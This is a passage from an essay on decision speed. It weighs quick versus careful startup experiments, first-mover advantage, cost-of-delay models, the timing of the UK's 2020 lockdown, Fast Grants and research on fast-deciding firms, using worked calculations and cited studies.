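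Suppose a founder has enough money for 50 weeks and needs one success to save the company. The founder can run ten quick trials of five weeks each, with a 5% chance of success per trial, or three careful trials of nearly 17 weeks each, with a 15% chance per trial. If a trial succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This gives 40% for the quick trials and 39% for the careful ones. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

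| Assumption | Ten quick trials | Three careful trials |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for a quick trial, 15% for a careful one | 40% | 39% |
| A careful trial has a 20% chance instead | 40% | 49% |
| Each failure adds one percentage point to the next trial's chance | 63% | 41% |
| A quick failure adds one point, a careful failure adds ten | 63% | 59% |
| All the trials test one idea, which has a 50% chance of being hopeless | 33% | 33% |

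If founders learn nothing from failure, care has to raise a trial's chance of success to about 16%, slightly more than triple, to match the quick trials. But what founders learn from each failure makes the biggest difference. If each failure raises the next trial's chance by one percentage point, the chance that at least one of the ten quick trials succeeds rises from 40% to 63%. Boyd's argument also needed something to carry over from one round to the next.

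The last row assumes that a good idea doubles each trial's chance, so the averages stay at 5% and 15%. Both methods do worse because a founder may spend the whole year on something that could never have worked. If the careful founder used the extra time to find three unrelated ideas, the chance of success would return to 39%. A quick founder could switch ideas too, but would first have to realise that the idea was the problem.

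### Do founders learn from their tests?

The best evidence on this comes from four randomised trials in Italy and Britain. The researchers taught some founders to work like scientists by writing down a theory of why the business should succeed, deriving predictions from it, testing them and revising the theory. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) reports the original trial, which gave 116 Italian startups ten training sessions and followed them for about a year. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) adds trials in Milan, Turin and London, bringing the total to 759 firms.

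The comparison group had the same number of sessions with the same instructors. Both groups learned to use customer interviews, surveys and A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different customers. The instructors let the comparison group use these tools however they liked, but pushed the other group to say in advance what they expected a test to show. Research assistants then phoned the founders about every four weeks, for nine months in London and up to 16 months elsewhere.

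One London founder who had the scientific training sold consumer electronics. He theorized that customers don't understand the technology and just want their problem solved. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices. They sold much better than the cards he advertised as ordinary products, and memory cards grew to a third of the business. The test was cheap and easy to reverse, but he learned more from it because he had a theory.

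Overall, 34% of the firms gave up their project during the study. Camuffo and colleagues estimate that the scientific training made firms 9.8 percentage points more likely to give up. In the original trial of 116 firms, the estimate was 3.5 points, which could easily have been due to chance.

In that first trial, the trained founders also made more radical changes to their customers or their offer, about 0.26 more per firm. This result did not recur in the later trials. Across all 759 firms, the training had no clear effect on the average number of radical changes, but it made founders 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one and 3.7 percentage points less likely to make more than two.

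The trained founders gave up about 2.7 weeks earlier on average, so the extra thinking doesn't seem to have slowed them down. But this average covers all 759 firms, including those whose founders didn't give up, so part of the gap is probably because more of the trained founders gave up.

The trained firms also earned about €7,000 more on average, a large difference given the overall average of about €15,800. But this estimate is shaky, because many firms earned nothing while one earned €1.49 million. That firm alone would raise the average of a group of roughly 380 firms by about €3,900, more than half the difference. In the 116-firm trial, the trained firms earned about €10,800 more, but this could well have been chance. Only the Turin trial showed a clear difference on its own, of about €3,300.

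Giving up more often isn't obviously good. The conference slides *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making* (Gambardella, 2018) give an example in which only 20 of every 100 ideas are worth pursuing. An uninformed founder approves 50 of the 100, so at least 30 are mistakes. A founder who tests ideas scientifically approves 30, which cuts the mistakes to as few as 10. But a founder who just became more pessimistic would also approve fewer ideas, and would drop some good ones.

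Camuffo and colleagues think that having a theory helps founders rank their ideas and start with better ones, but also makes them more aware of what could go wrong. In their explanation, founders commit to an idea only if its chance of success seems to exceed some threshold, and this awareness leads them to raise the threshold. These founders' higher revenue is some evidence that they weren't just being pessimistic, but nobody can observe how the abandoned ideas would have done.

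These trials suggest that founders learn more from a test if they work out beforehand what it should show, and in the worked example this kind of learning is the reason to favour quick trials. The studies don't compare fast founders with slow ones, since both groups spent the same time in training.

*Knowledge Problems and Entrepreneurial Strategy*, Jin's 2023 dissertation at Virginia Tech, directly compared releasing a minimum viable product and adapting it with designing a whole product before testing it, though only in a computer simulation. The simulation resembles a standard family of models in which the value of each part of a design depends on the other parts, so improving one feature can make another worse. Jin concluded that designing the whole product first is preferable when complexity is high and chance matters little.

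This makes sense for products whose parts only work together. Suppose someone tests a delivery service with two drivers. Customers may hate it because their food arrives cold, though they would have loved it with 50 drivers. The founder would quickly conclude, wrongly, that customers don't want the service. Jin adds that the first people to try a product often differ from ordinary customers, so their feedback can also mislead. The simulation shows how quick testing could fail, but it doesn't measure how many real startups are in this position.

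### Arriving first

In *Blitzscaling* (2018), LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Chris Yeh advised some companies to put speed ahead of efficiency, even under uncertainty, to reach a dominant size before anyone else. This makes most sense when each new user makes the product more useful to the others. If all your friends are on one social network, you may never switch to a slightly better one. Hoffman and Yeh also treated the lack of a product that people want as a limit on growth.

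Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, list four ways for the first company to keep its lead: benefit from these network effects, develop technology that others can't copy, take scarce resources such as the best locations, or make it hard for customers to switch. They recommend being suspicious of any claim of first-mover advantage that doesn't name a plausible mechanism. They write that internet companies and their investors raced to be first in the 1990s without thinking carefully about this.

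Followers have advantages too, because they can copy the pioneer and avoid its mistakes. Lieberman and Montgomery cite early studies by Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost. Imitators had duplicated 60% of the patented innovations within four years of their introduction.

For a long time, the data seemed to favour pioneers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail?*, studies of one large business database found that pioneers had an average market share of around 30%, compared with 19% for early followers and 13% for late entrants. More than 70% of the market leaders in the database were pioneers.

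Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, pointed out that this database included only surviving businesses. It also relied on one person at each business to say whether the business had been a pioneer, and 52% said it had. Once the real pioneer has closed, people at a successful later company may come to believe they were first.

Golder and Tellis studied historical records on about 500 brands in 50 product categories, and counted as the pioneer whichever company had first sold the product. According to Branding Strategy Insider's *5 Keys To Building Enduring Market Leaders*, they found that 47% of pioneers had failed, that pioneers' average market share was 10%, and that pioneers led in only 11% of categories.

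Counting the failures is enough to lower pioneers' average market share substantially. If surviving pioneers hold 30% of their markets but 47% of all pioneers have failed, the average for all pioneers is about 16%. The remaining gap between 16% and 10% must have other causes, such as the stricter definition of a pioneer.

The companies that led their markets early on entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer and did much better in the long run. Some entered much sooner. Remington Rand sold a mainframe computer to the US Census Bureau in 1951, IBM entered the market in 1953, and by 1955 IBM dominated it. Entering soon after the pioneer can therefore be very valuable, even when being first isn't.

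The result depends partly on how researchers define a market. Golder and Tellis classed Xerox as a follower because other companies had already sold copiers. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox was the pioneer in plain-paper copiers. The objection is reasonable, but if researchers can choose how narrowly to define a market after seeing who won, they can classify almost any winner as a pioneer.

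A pioneer's advantage can also be real but temporary. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study in which pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Many founders would accept 12 good years, especially if they plan to sell the company. But this study used the same database of survivors, so it doesn't show how likely founders are to get those years. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry*, which covers 34 categories of consumer goods, also compares surviving brands. Pioneers kept a larger lead in market share if the second entrant took longer to arrive, but that entrant had caught up after more than two decades.

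The advantage of arriving first also depends on the type of product. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* reports that pioneers did better where customers cared more about variety and worse where customers cared more about quality. Pioneers also failed more often in categories where later entrants benefited strongly from newer technology. So founders in fields where technology is improving quickly may have less reason to hurry into the market, even though such fields often feel the most urgent.

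### Growing before the idea works

Hiring many people early is one way to try to hold a market. *When do startups scale?* (Lee and Kim, 2024) describes a trade-off between two risks. A startup that expands early gives competitors less time to copy its idea, but is more likely to commit itself to a bad one. Companies don't announce when they start to scale, so Lee and Kim used a dataset of 6.3 million job postings. According to the Strategic Management Society, they treated a startup's first advertisement for a manager or salesperson as the sign that it had started to scale.

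Startups that began to scale within 12 months of founding were 20 to 40% more likely to fail. This link was weaker among startups that ran A/B tests, which fits the idea that scaling early is dangerous because founders commit before they have learned enough. Lee and Kim advise founders to experiment until they are confident that people want the product, and only then to hire and expand.

Lee had learned this from his own startup. Its investors told him to "move fast and break things" and always outpace his competitors, Knowledge at Wharton reports. He followed the advice, and the company spent its cash on growth without thinking carefully about strategy. Lee blames this for its collapse.

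The job-posting study shows a correlation, so early hiring may not have caused all of the extra failures. Founders with weak ideas may hire salespeople soonest, perhaps because the product isn't selling. A defender of blitzscaling could argue that failure rates are the wrong measure, since the returns from a few enormous successes can cover the losses from many failures.

This defence is correct in principle, and we can work out how much bigger the successes would have to be. Suppose half of the startups that wait to scale fail. If scaling early makes failure 20% more likely, 60% fail and the share that survive drops from 50% to 40%. The survivors then have to be worth 25% more on average to make up for it. If failure is 40% more likely, only 30% survive, and they have to be worth 67% more. A company in a market with strong network effects might gain that much, but a chain of gyms probably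 would not.

Fast growth can also make a company worse to work in. Bort, Wiklund and Yu (2025), in *Firm Growth and the Job Satisfaction of the Startup Workforce*, studied 7,962 employees at 263 startups. Job satisfaction was highest when headcount grew at a moderate rate, and lower when it grew very slowly or very quickly. Rapid sales growth also reduced satisfaction indirectly, through problems with managers' performance.

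### What successful founders can't tell us

Founders who moved fast and got rich often recommend moving fast. Suppose 900 founders move fast and 100 are careful, and that 1% of the fast founders and 3% of the careful ones become famous. Journalists will find nine famous founders who moved fast and three who were careful. Three quarters of the advice will favour speed, although in this example being careful tripled a founder's chances.

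Famous founders can still be right, and they can describe how they worked in useful detail. But they can't tell us how many people worked the same way and failed. Howard Johnson's pioneered restaurant franchising and was once the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants. It has since disappeared, and few people now study it to learn about being first.

In Amazon's 2015 shareholder letter, Jeff Bezos wrote that people should always accept a 10% chance of a payoff of 100 times their stake. Such a bet returns ten times the stake on average, but someone who makes ten of them still has about a 35% chance of losing them all. Amazon could afford those losses by 2015, when it passed $100 billion in annual sales. A founder who has to stake the whole company on each bet will probably go out of business before one pays off.

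### Cheap mistakes

The claim that founders can undo most mistakes is the most convincing of the three, if they apply it only to choices that are easy to undo. Amazon's marketplace for other sellers followed two failures, Auctions and zShops. According to Amazon's 2015 letter, the company learned from them and kept trying, and by then other sellers accounted for close to half of the units sold on its site. These failures did little harm to Amazon because the rest of its business could carry on without them.

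In Amazon's shareholder letter for 2016, Bezos suggested making most decisions with about 70% of the information one would like to have. He thought that waiting for 90% usually means being too slow. The advice is a useful warning against waiting for certainty, but nobody can measure whether they have 70% of the information, and Bezos offered no data for the figure. The percentage also doesn't reflect how important the missing information is. A founder may know the cost of every component and the plans of every competitor but have no idea whether anyone will pay for the product. That gap could matter more than everything the founder knows, and a week of talking to customers might be enough to fill it.

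In the same letter, Bezos recommended that people "disagree and commit", meaning that they state their objection and then support the decision anyway. He did this when his team wanted to make a television programme that he doubted. The rule saves the time people would spend reaching agreement, which is often the slowest part of a decision, and still lets anyone raise a problem. Bezos also advised people to take deep disagreements to senior managers quickly because otherwise, he wrote, whoever has more stamina wins.

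Facebook went further than Amazon in accepting mistakes. Its motto for years was "move fast and break things", and in 2012 Mark Zuckerberg told prospective shareholders that a company that never breaks anything probably isn't moving fast enough. Facebook's mistakes were reversible, but fixing them took time. In 2014 Zuckerberg changed the motto to "move fast with stable infrastructure", explaining that the old approach had stopped making the company faster because engineers kept having to slow down to fix their bugs.

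Following the two mottos also affects other people differently. If a website shows the wrong colour to a few thousand users for an hour, the company can fix it and nobody is worse off. If it exposes their private messages, the company can repair the code within minutes, but the users can't make anyone forget what they have read, so a founder who calls this a two-way door is thinking only about the company.

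When a choice is easy for everyone involved to undo and its result will soon be clear, founders should usually just try something. The argument for quick trials is strong here, and it doesn't depend on reaching a market first or on the habits of famous companies. Founders should still write down what they expect before they start, which takes a few minutes and makes a bad result harder to explain away. The founder with the memory cards needed little deliberation to try a new advertisement, but he would have needed much more before signing a ten-year lease on a warehouse to store them.

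Companies can also make more of their choices reversible. A software team might spend a month building a system that releases each change to 1% of users and withdraws it automatically if something goes wrong. That month delays other work, but afterwards the team can safely make many small decisions in an afternoon.

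## What a delayed decision costs

The cost of delay is the value lost for each unit of time that a decision or action is delayed. A software team that spends a month building a safer release system can't tell whether the month is worthwhile without knowing the cost of delaying its other work. A two-week delay might cost nothing, cost a few thousand pounds, or leave a problem 25 times as big, depending on how the loss changes with time.

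### A steady loss

In the simplest case every week of delay costs the same amount. If each week costs c and the decision comes t weeks late, then

cost = c × t

Suppose a firm is choosing an accounting program that will save its staff £10,000 worth of work a week. If it takes three weeks too long to choose, it loses £30,000. For the same reason, it would be worth paying a contractor up to £10,000 to get the program running a week sooner.

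Donald Reinertsen, who writes about the economics of product development, brought this way of thinking to software. O'Reilly's *Cost of Delay* describes his measure as the income a company loses if a project is a month late. Reinertsen reported in 2009 that about 85% of product managers didn't know this figure for their own projects, and *Price Your Time* (2026) repeats the claim as still true. The loss may be smaller than managers expect. According to O'Reilly's *Time-To-Market Is Not Free*, a day's delay can cost less than $1,000, while finishing sooner tends to mean a more expensive product, a bigger development budget or fewer features.

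The formula holds only if the lost weeks are never made up. If the firm will replace its accounting program on a fixed date, a three-week delay removes three weeks of savings. But if it will use the program for 100 weeks whenever it starts, the delay only postpones £1 million of savings by three weeks. At 5% interest a year, that costs about £3,000, a tenth of the first estimate.

Product delays seem to be expensive. Food Logistics' *What are late product launches really costing you* cites research by Singhal and Hendricks in which announcements of product delays reduced shareholder value by about 12% on average. This figure doesn't show the cost of each week of delay, though. Investors may mark the company down both for the lost sales and because they think less of its managers.

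### A deadline

Some actions are worth nothing after a certain date, such as a speech to persuade voters once the vote is over. If the action is worth V, a delay costs nothing as long as the work still finishes in time, and costs V if it doesn't. People rarely know exactly how long the work will take, so the expected cost is

expected cost = V × P(w > T − d)

Here w is the number of weeks the work takes, T is the number of weeks until the deadline, d is the delay before starting, and P is the probability that the work takes longer than the time left.

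Suppose a charity wants to respond to a government consultation that closes in six weeks. It thinks the response has a 70% chance of taking four weeks, a 20% chance of taking five and a 10% chance of taking six. If it starts now, it will finish in time. The first week of delay creates a 10% chance of missing the deadline, the second raises this to 30%, and the third raises it to 100%, so the third week adds seven times as much risk as the first.

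NASA's InSight lander was due to leave for Mars in March 2016, but engineers couldn't fix a leak in one of its instruments in time. Earth and Mars are in suitable positions only about every 26 months, so InSight left in May 2018. The mission was still valuable. Missing a deadline often means waiting for the next opportunity, and V is then only the loss from that wait. People with short AI timelines also face something like a deadline, but they don't know the date.

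### A hazard that compounds

Delay can do the most damage when a problem grows in proportion to its own size. If the problem has size N now and doubles every D days, then after a delay of t days its size is

N × 2^(t/D)

If a problem doubles in size every three days, a week's delay multiplies it by 2^(7/3), or about five. A thousand infections become about 5,000. Each day of delay adds more infections than the day before, from 260 on the first day to more than 1,000 on the seventh.

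| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Growth in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2.73 days | 5.9 times | 35 times |
| 3 days | 5.0 times | 25 times |
| 7 days | 2.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |

The top row is close to what happened in Britain early in 2020. Dropkin (2020), in *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0*, used death records to estimate an initial growth rate of 0.254 a day, or a doubling every 2.73 days.

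Delays in information add to the harm when a problem is compounding. If infections double every three days and officials are looking at figures from two weeks ago, the outbreak is about 25 times as big as it looks. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulated an outbreak in which the government adjusted restrictions in response to case counts. When the counts were two days old instead of 14, total cases were 80% lower and restrictions were slightly milder on average.

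### One week in March 2020

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry into the country's response to the pandemic, concluded in November 2025 that the mandatory lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have come a week earlier. According to its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, a reduction of 48%.

The figure comes from a model by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), published in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They simulated infections by age group in seven regions, modelling hospitals and care homes separately, and fitted the simulation to data on deaths, admissions, tests and antibodies. They then reran it with lockdown on different dates.

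| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths by 1 July | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| 23 March | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

In this model, the week's delay before 23 March multiplied deaths by 1.9, and a further week would have multiplied them by 2.7. Both are well below the factor of five that the doubling formula gives. One likely reason is that the formula assumes that action stops growth everywhere at once, whereas Knock and colleagues estimated that infections in care homes kept rising after lockdown began. Care homes accounted for 28% of deaths by August.

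Another simulation, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, produced a larger effect, with 34,000 fewer deaths if measures had started a week earlier. It also suggested that the earlier start could have shortened the full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

In its February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the Inquiry's statement that modelling had "established" the reduction. The regulator had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the simulation moved both the mandatory lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the 23,000 isn't the effect of moving the lockdown alone. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definitive but stood by the conclusion about timing because it rested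 on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard.

Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, had already raised a more serious problem. Knock and colleagues' model lets the trend in transmission change only at 12 chosen dates, which match government announcements and interventions. When Wood and Wit rebuilt the model with a flexible curve and corrected some of its assumptions about how quickly the disease progresses, infections appeared to have been falling for some days before lockdown. Wood and Wit concluded that the model gave no sound basis for estimating deaths under a different lockdown date.

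Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, got a similar result by working backwards from dates of death. A survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms started also suggested an early peak. In the ten countries the paper covers, infections peaked at the time of a full lockdown in only two cases, the first Belgian lockdown and the second Italian one.

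This seriously weakens the claim that lockdown stopped the first wave from growing, but it does much less to weaken the claim that a week mattered. If voluntary measures and people's own caution stopped the growth, the same changes a week earlier would have stopped it when far fewer people had the virus. The Inquiry thought that earlier advisory restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. By its account, lockdown was already unavoidable when ministers first considered it, so milder measures were no longer enough, and no one had written down a deadline for trying them.

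In UnHerd (2025), the economist David Paton cited a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by only about 3% on average, and a study that found countries that acted earlier did not have lower excess deaths. These comparisons deserve some weight, but governments facing the worst outbreaks had the most reason to act early, which could hide a real benefit.

The harm from a week's delay also varies. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a model of the epidemic on the island of Ireland, found that earlier lockdowns would mostly have reduced hospital admissions substantially. The result was inconclusive for starting the second lockdown a week earlier, and people had already been reducing their contacts before that lockdown began. Knock and colleagues add that an earlier first lockdown in England could have led to a larger second wave, unless the autumn measures had also come sooner.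 The delay in March 2020 probably caused thousands of deaths, but the figure of 23,000 is much less certain than the Inquiry's summary suggested.

### Speed over perfection

Ten days before the UK lockdown, a journalist asked the World Health Organization what the world could learn from Ebola. Michael Ryan, who ran its emergencies programme, answered that "speed trumps perfection" and that anyone who needs to be right before moving will never win. He said the greatest error was to be paralysed by the fear of failure. The transcript is in Rev's *World Health Organization COVID-19 Update March 13, 2020* (2020).

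Ryan's argument works if mistakes made by acting can be corrected and are smaller than mistakes made by waiting. Both are usually true of the methods he had in mind, which were finding cases, tracing their contacts and isolating them. Someone quarantined who turns out not to have the virus loses a couple of weeks, but nobody can reverse an infection that happened while officials waited for better data.

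Mistakes in a national lockdown are harder to correct. Ryan recognised this in the same briefing, when he called social distancing very costly and said governments should use it only for a limited time. But the Inquiry found that none of the UK's four governments had a strategy for when or how to leave the first lockdown, and children couldn't get back the months of school they missed. The argument for speed over perfection was therefore strong for testing and tracing at once, but weaker for lockdown unless governments also planned how to notice a mistake and stop.

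### Costs that spread to other people

A late decision also affects people who have no part in making it. Suppose the director of the ten-person research group takes two weeks to choose a computing supplier, and six members can't run their experiments until then. If they do nothing, the group loses 12 person-weeks. More likely, they will guess which supplier the director will choose and start preparing for it. If they have a 40% chance of guessing wrong and having to start again, the expected loss is 4.8 person-weeks. Guessing is better than sitting idle, but some of the work may need undoing, which is why PMI's *Why Looking at Delays in the Value Stream Is So Important* warns that delays increase the total amount of work.

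A late decision may also delay others. Suppose the director can consider only one decision at a time. A decision about premises will take four weeks and costs the group £5,000 for each week it remains open. A decision about software will take one week and costs £4,000 a week.

If the director starts with the premises, the delay to that decision costs £20,000. The software decision then comes at the end of week five and its delay costs another £20,000, for a total of £40,000. Starting with the software costs £4,000 for the software and £25,000 for the premises, or £29,000. The director saves £11,000 by changing the order, without thinking any faster about either question. Reinertsen's rule is to divide each item's cost of delay by the time it takes and start with the highest result. The rule works for losses that build up at a steady rate, so it would be wrong here if the lease on the premises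 ran out in four weeks.

### Fast Grants

Fortune (2023) reported that in March 2020 many American scientists were waiting for permission to spend their existing federal grants on Covid research. Tyler Cowen, an economist, and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, thought the US National Institutes of Health was moving too slowly. They started Fast Grants, which offered scientists $10,000 to $500,000 and, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*, promised a decision within 48 hours.

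The programme opened about ten days after its organisers had the idea. RealKM (2021) reports that they expected a few hundred applications at most and received 4,000 serious ones within a week. During 2020 they raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants.

Narrow rules made it easier to decide quickly. Applicants had to be lead researchers already working on Covid, with projects that could help within six months. A bad grant would waste money, on average less than $200,000, but the organisers could still make better ones the next day.

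The organisers later surveyed the recipients. In Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), Cowen reports that 32% said the grant had sped up their work by "a few months", and 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without it. One recipient was SalivaDirect, a successful spit test from Yale University, whose developers couldn't get timely funding from their own School of Public Health.

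These answers are encouraging, but they come from grant recipients, who had reason to be grateful. They also don't separate the effect of speed from the effect of money. A scientist whose project wouldn't have happened without the grant might have done it equally well if the money had arrived three months later. And the survey doesn't cover the large majority of applicants, who got no grant. Some of their projects may have been better than the ones the reviewers chose in two days, and a slower review might have picked them out.

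The organisers could have learned what the money achieved by choosing at random among the borderline applications and following both the funded and unfunded applicants. To measure the value of speed, they would have had to pay some winners late, which would have been hard to justify during a pandemic.

The case for Fast Grants rests only partly on the survey. When a disease is killing thousands of people a day, getting a test or treatment a few months sooner is worth a lot, so the programme could be worthwhile even if many of its grants failed. The programme shows that a funder can decide in days, but it doesn't show how much worse its choices were as a result.

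### Urgency that people misjudge

People often treat a date as fixed because somebody has announced it. In 2021 the UK's governments postponed their planned dates for relaxing restrictions when the more infectious Delta variant arrived, so that more people could be vaccinated first. They had set the dates themselves and could move them, and each week of waiting gave more people some protection. A team can make the opposite mistake by assuming that a deadline will move because the last one did.

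Losses from delay are easy to miss because nobody records them. A company's accounts include the salaries of the people who reviewed a product, but not the sales lost by launching it in August instead of May. If delaying a decision costs £2,000 a week, no single week seems urgent, but a year's delay costs more than £100,000.

Fast decisions can have unrecorded losses too. Wood and colleagues point out that when the UK government estimated the harms of lockdown in July 2020, it left out any beyond five years. By their estimate, the widening gap in life expectancy between richer and poorer areas after the 2008 financial crisis took 9 to 12 million years of life from the UK population, while the Covid measures saved no more than about 3 million. The comparison is speculative, since the economic damage from the pandemic may not have similar effects and some of it would have happened without a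 lockdown. Still, a five-year estimate will miss most of a harm that takes twenty years to appear.

### Finding out which shape a delay has

The most useful first step for a group is to ask what a one-week delay would change, and then what a second week would add. If the two answers are about the same, the loss is steady, and the group should try to estimate the loss per week. It should also ask whether the delay would permanently lose those weeks of benefits or just make the benefits start and finish later.

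If somebody mentions a deadline, the group can ask who set it, what would happen the day after it passed, and whether the person who set it has moved such a deadline before. The group should also ask how long the work could take if it goes badly, since that determines how much time it can spare.

A compounding problem should show up in repeated measurements. If incidents counted at equal intervals number 100, 130 and 160, the problem is growing steadily, by 30 each time. If they number 100, 130 and 169, it is compounding, because each count is 30% higher than the last. Three noisy counts often won't be enough to tell which pattern holds, and by the time the difference is obvious it may be late to act. The group therefore also has to ask whether and how each case produces more cases, and whether the proposed action would interrupt that process.

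Finally, somebody should ask the people waiting for the decision what they are doing in the meantime. The director may think the choice of computing supplier has no deadline and that delay does almost no harm, while six colleagues are preparing to work with a supplier that won't be chosen.

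## Whether organisations that decide fast perform better

Researchers have compared companies that decide fast with slower ones since the 1980s, and on average the fast ones perform slightly better. It is much harder to tell how much of the difference is due to their speed. Deciding fast can avoid losses from delay, but it can also lead to bad choices, so its overall effect isn't obvious.

### Eight computer makers

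In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), Eisenhardt studied eight microcomputer makers in 1984 and 1985. IBM had recently entered the industry, demand was growing at double-digit rates, and market information was often missing or out of date. Eisenhardt's team interviewed every top manager at each firm about one or two recent major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product. The interviews usually lasted 90 minutes to two hours, and the interviewers mostly asked what people had done and when, to limit the effects of hindsight.

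Eisenhardt timed each decision from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting or looking for information, until the managers committed to act. The table uses her pseudonyms for the firms.

| Firm | Months per decision | Sales, 1983 to 1984 | After the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triumph | 1.5 and 1.5 | Up | Sales up 50%, broke even |
| Forefront | 2 | Up | Sales tripled, sold shares to the public |
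| Zap | 3 | Up | Sales up 50%, sold shares to the public |
| Promise | 4 | Up | Sales up 500%, smaller losses |
| Omicron | 12 and 6 | Flat | New chief executive, sales up 50%, profitable |
| Neutron | 12 | Flat | Bankrupt |
| Alpha | 12 | Down | Sales down 1%, profitable |
| Presidential | 18 | Flat | Sales down 30%, still losing money |

The four fast firms all grew afterwards. Omicron was the only slow firm that grew, and its managers said the new chief executive had sped up decisions. But even the fast firms took six weeks to four months to decide, so the ten-person research group could hold its two-week review and still decide sooner than any of these companies.

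### How the fast firms did it

Eisenhardt found that managers who decided quickly used more information and considered more options than those who decided slowly. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that managers save time by gathering less information, considering fewer options and consulting fewer people.

The fast teams constantly tracked orders, cash, stock, engineering milestones and competitors' moves, and met two or three times a week to review operations. Zap decided to look for a partner because its cash projections showed that it would soon run short of money. The slow teams paid less attention to current figures, and some put their effort into forecasts instead. Omicron's managers spent about six months predicting technical trends.

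This makes the measured times slightly misleading. Zap held three operations meetings a week, or about 150 a year, and its measured time of three months excludes those held before anyone raised the question of a partner. Zap's managers had done some of the slow work beforehand, as pilots do in training.

The fast teams also compared several options at once, though they spent less time analysing each one. Zap negotiated with several possible partners while looking into bank loans, venture capital and a sale of shares. When its first choice of partner withdrew, the chief executive quickly made a deal with the second. By contrast, Presidential spent nine months on a single product option, and when that collapsed it needed another five months to find a new one. Eisenhardt thought that comparing options makes each one easier to judge and keeps managers from becoming too attached to any of them.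 At Promise, managers sometimes proposed options they didn't support to get them discussed.

The chief executives who decided fast consulted the whole team but relied most on the advice of one or two very experienced people. Triumph's new chief executive found nobody suitable in the company, so he hired a 55-year-old consultant who had run two other companies. Among the slow firms, Omicron's chief executive relied on advisers aged 32 and 33, and the other three firms had no such adviser.

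Disagreement was about as common in fast teams as in slow ones, but the fast teams had a way to end it, which a manager at Promise called "consensus with qualification". Everyone gave their view and the team tried to agree. If it couldn't, the chief executive chose, often with the manager whose department was most affected.

Forefront's managers disagreed about whether to develop a new product. Some thought the company needed it to answer a competitor, some thought it would take engineers away from a more innovative project, and others wanted to extend an existing product. They argued about it in a series of meetings, and the chief executive made the decision at one of them. Some managers still disagreed, but most of the managers Eisenhardt interviewed cared more about having a say than about making the choice themselves, except in their own areas.

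Presidential waited for everyone to agree, which in practice gave every manager a veto. The argument lasted a year and ended only when several opponents left the company. At Alpha, the chief executive worked alone on one product idea for most of a year. The rest of the team rejected it less than a month before the annual meeting, so he quickly picked another without consulting anyone. Alpha's decision took 12 months, but its managers barely deliberated about the product he chose.

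The fast teams made related decisions together. In six weeks Triumph chose a new strategy and a new product, scheduled three product releases and rewrote the company's budget. Omicron's managers took a year to decide whether to change strategy, then six months to choose a new one. Eisenhardt thought working out practical details gave managers the confidence to act, because a big decision is more frightening when it stays abstract.

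These tactics are sensible, and most help people think as well as save time. But Eisenhardt developed the theory by repeatedly comparing it with the same eight firms, so those firms can't also test it. Eisenhardt called the evidence on performance "tenuous" and warned that a chief executive who makes snap decisions might make fatal errors.

### What a correlation of 0.21 means

*Fast or Slow* (Kolev, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) pooled 239 results from 127 studies and separately analysed the speed of deciding, implementing decisions and responding to competitors. The table gives the average correlation of each with firm performance and two ways to interpret it.

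| Type of speed | Correlation with performance | Share of variance | Chance that the faster of two firms performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 0.21 | 4.4% | 57% |
| Implementation | 0.22 | 4.8% | 57% |
| Response | 0.10 | 1.0% | 53% |

Squaring a correlation r gives the share of variance, so about 96% of the variation in firms' performance is unrelated to how fast they decide. The last column takes two firms at random and assumes that speed and performance both follow a bell curve, in which case the chance is

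1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If speed didn't matter, the chance would be 50%. A seven-percentage-point edge could matter across thousands of firms, but we can infer very little about how well one company is doing from how fast it decides.

Of the three kinds of speed, response speed is the closest to Boyd's idea of outpacing an opponent, and it has the weakest association with performance. Implementation speed is as strongly associated with performance as decision speed, so a company that wants to be faster doesn't necessarily have to spend less time thinking.

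In a *request for papers on organizational speed*, Kolev also asked for unpublished studies, which helps correct for journals' preference for striking results. Kolev accepted many measures of performance, from return on assets to the success of a project. An average across such varied studies can hide differences between them, and Kolev and colleagues found that the associations between speed and performance varied with the firms' circumstances and the researchers' methods.

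### When speed helps and when it harms

Whether faster-deciding companies perform better seems to depend partly on how quickly their surroundings change. Judge and Miller found in 1991 that fast decisions went with higher performance only in fast-moving industries. But in every setting they studied, faster teams considered many alternatives at once, so at least this part of Eisenhardt's account holds outside the microcomputer industry.

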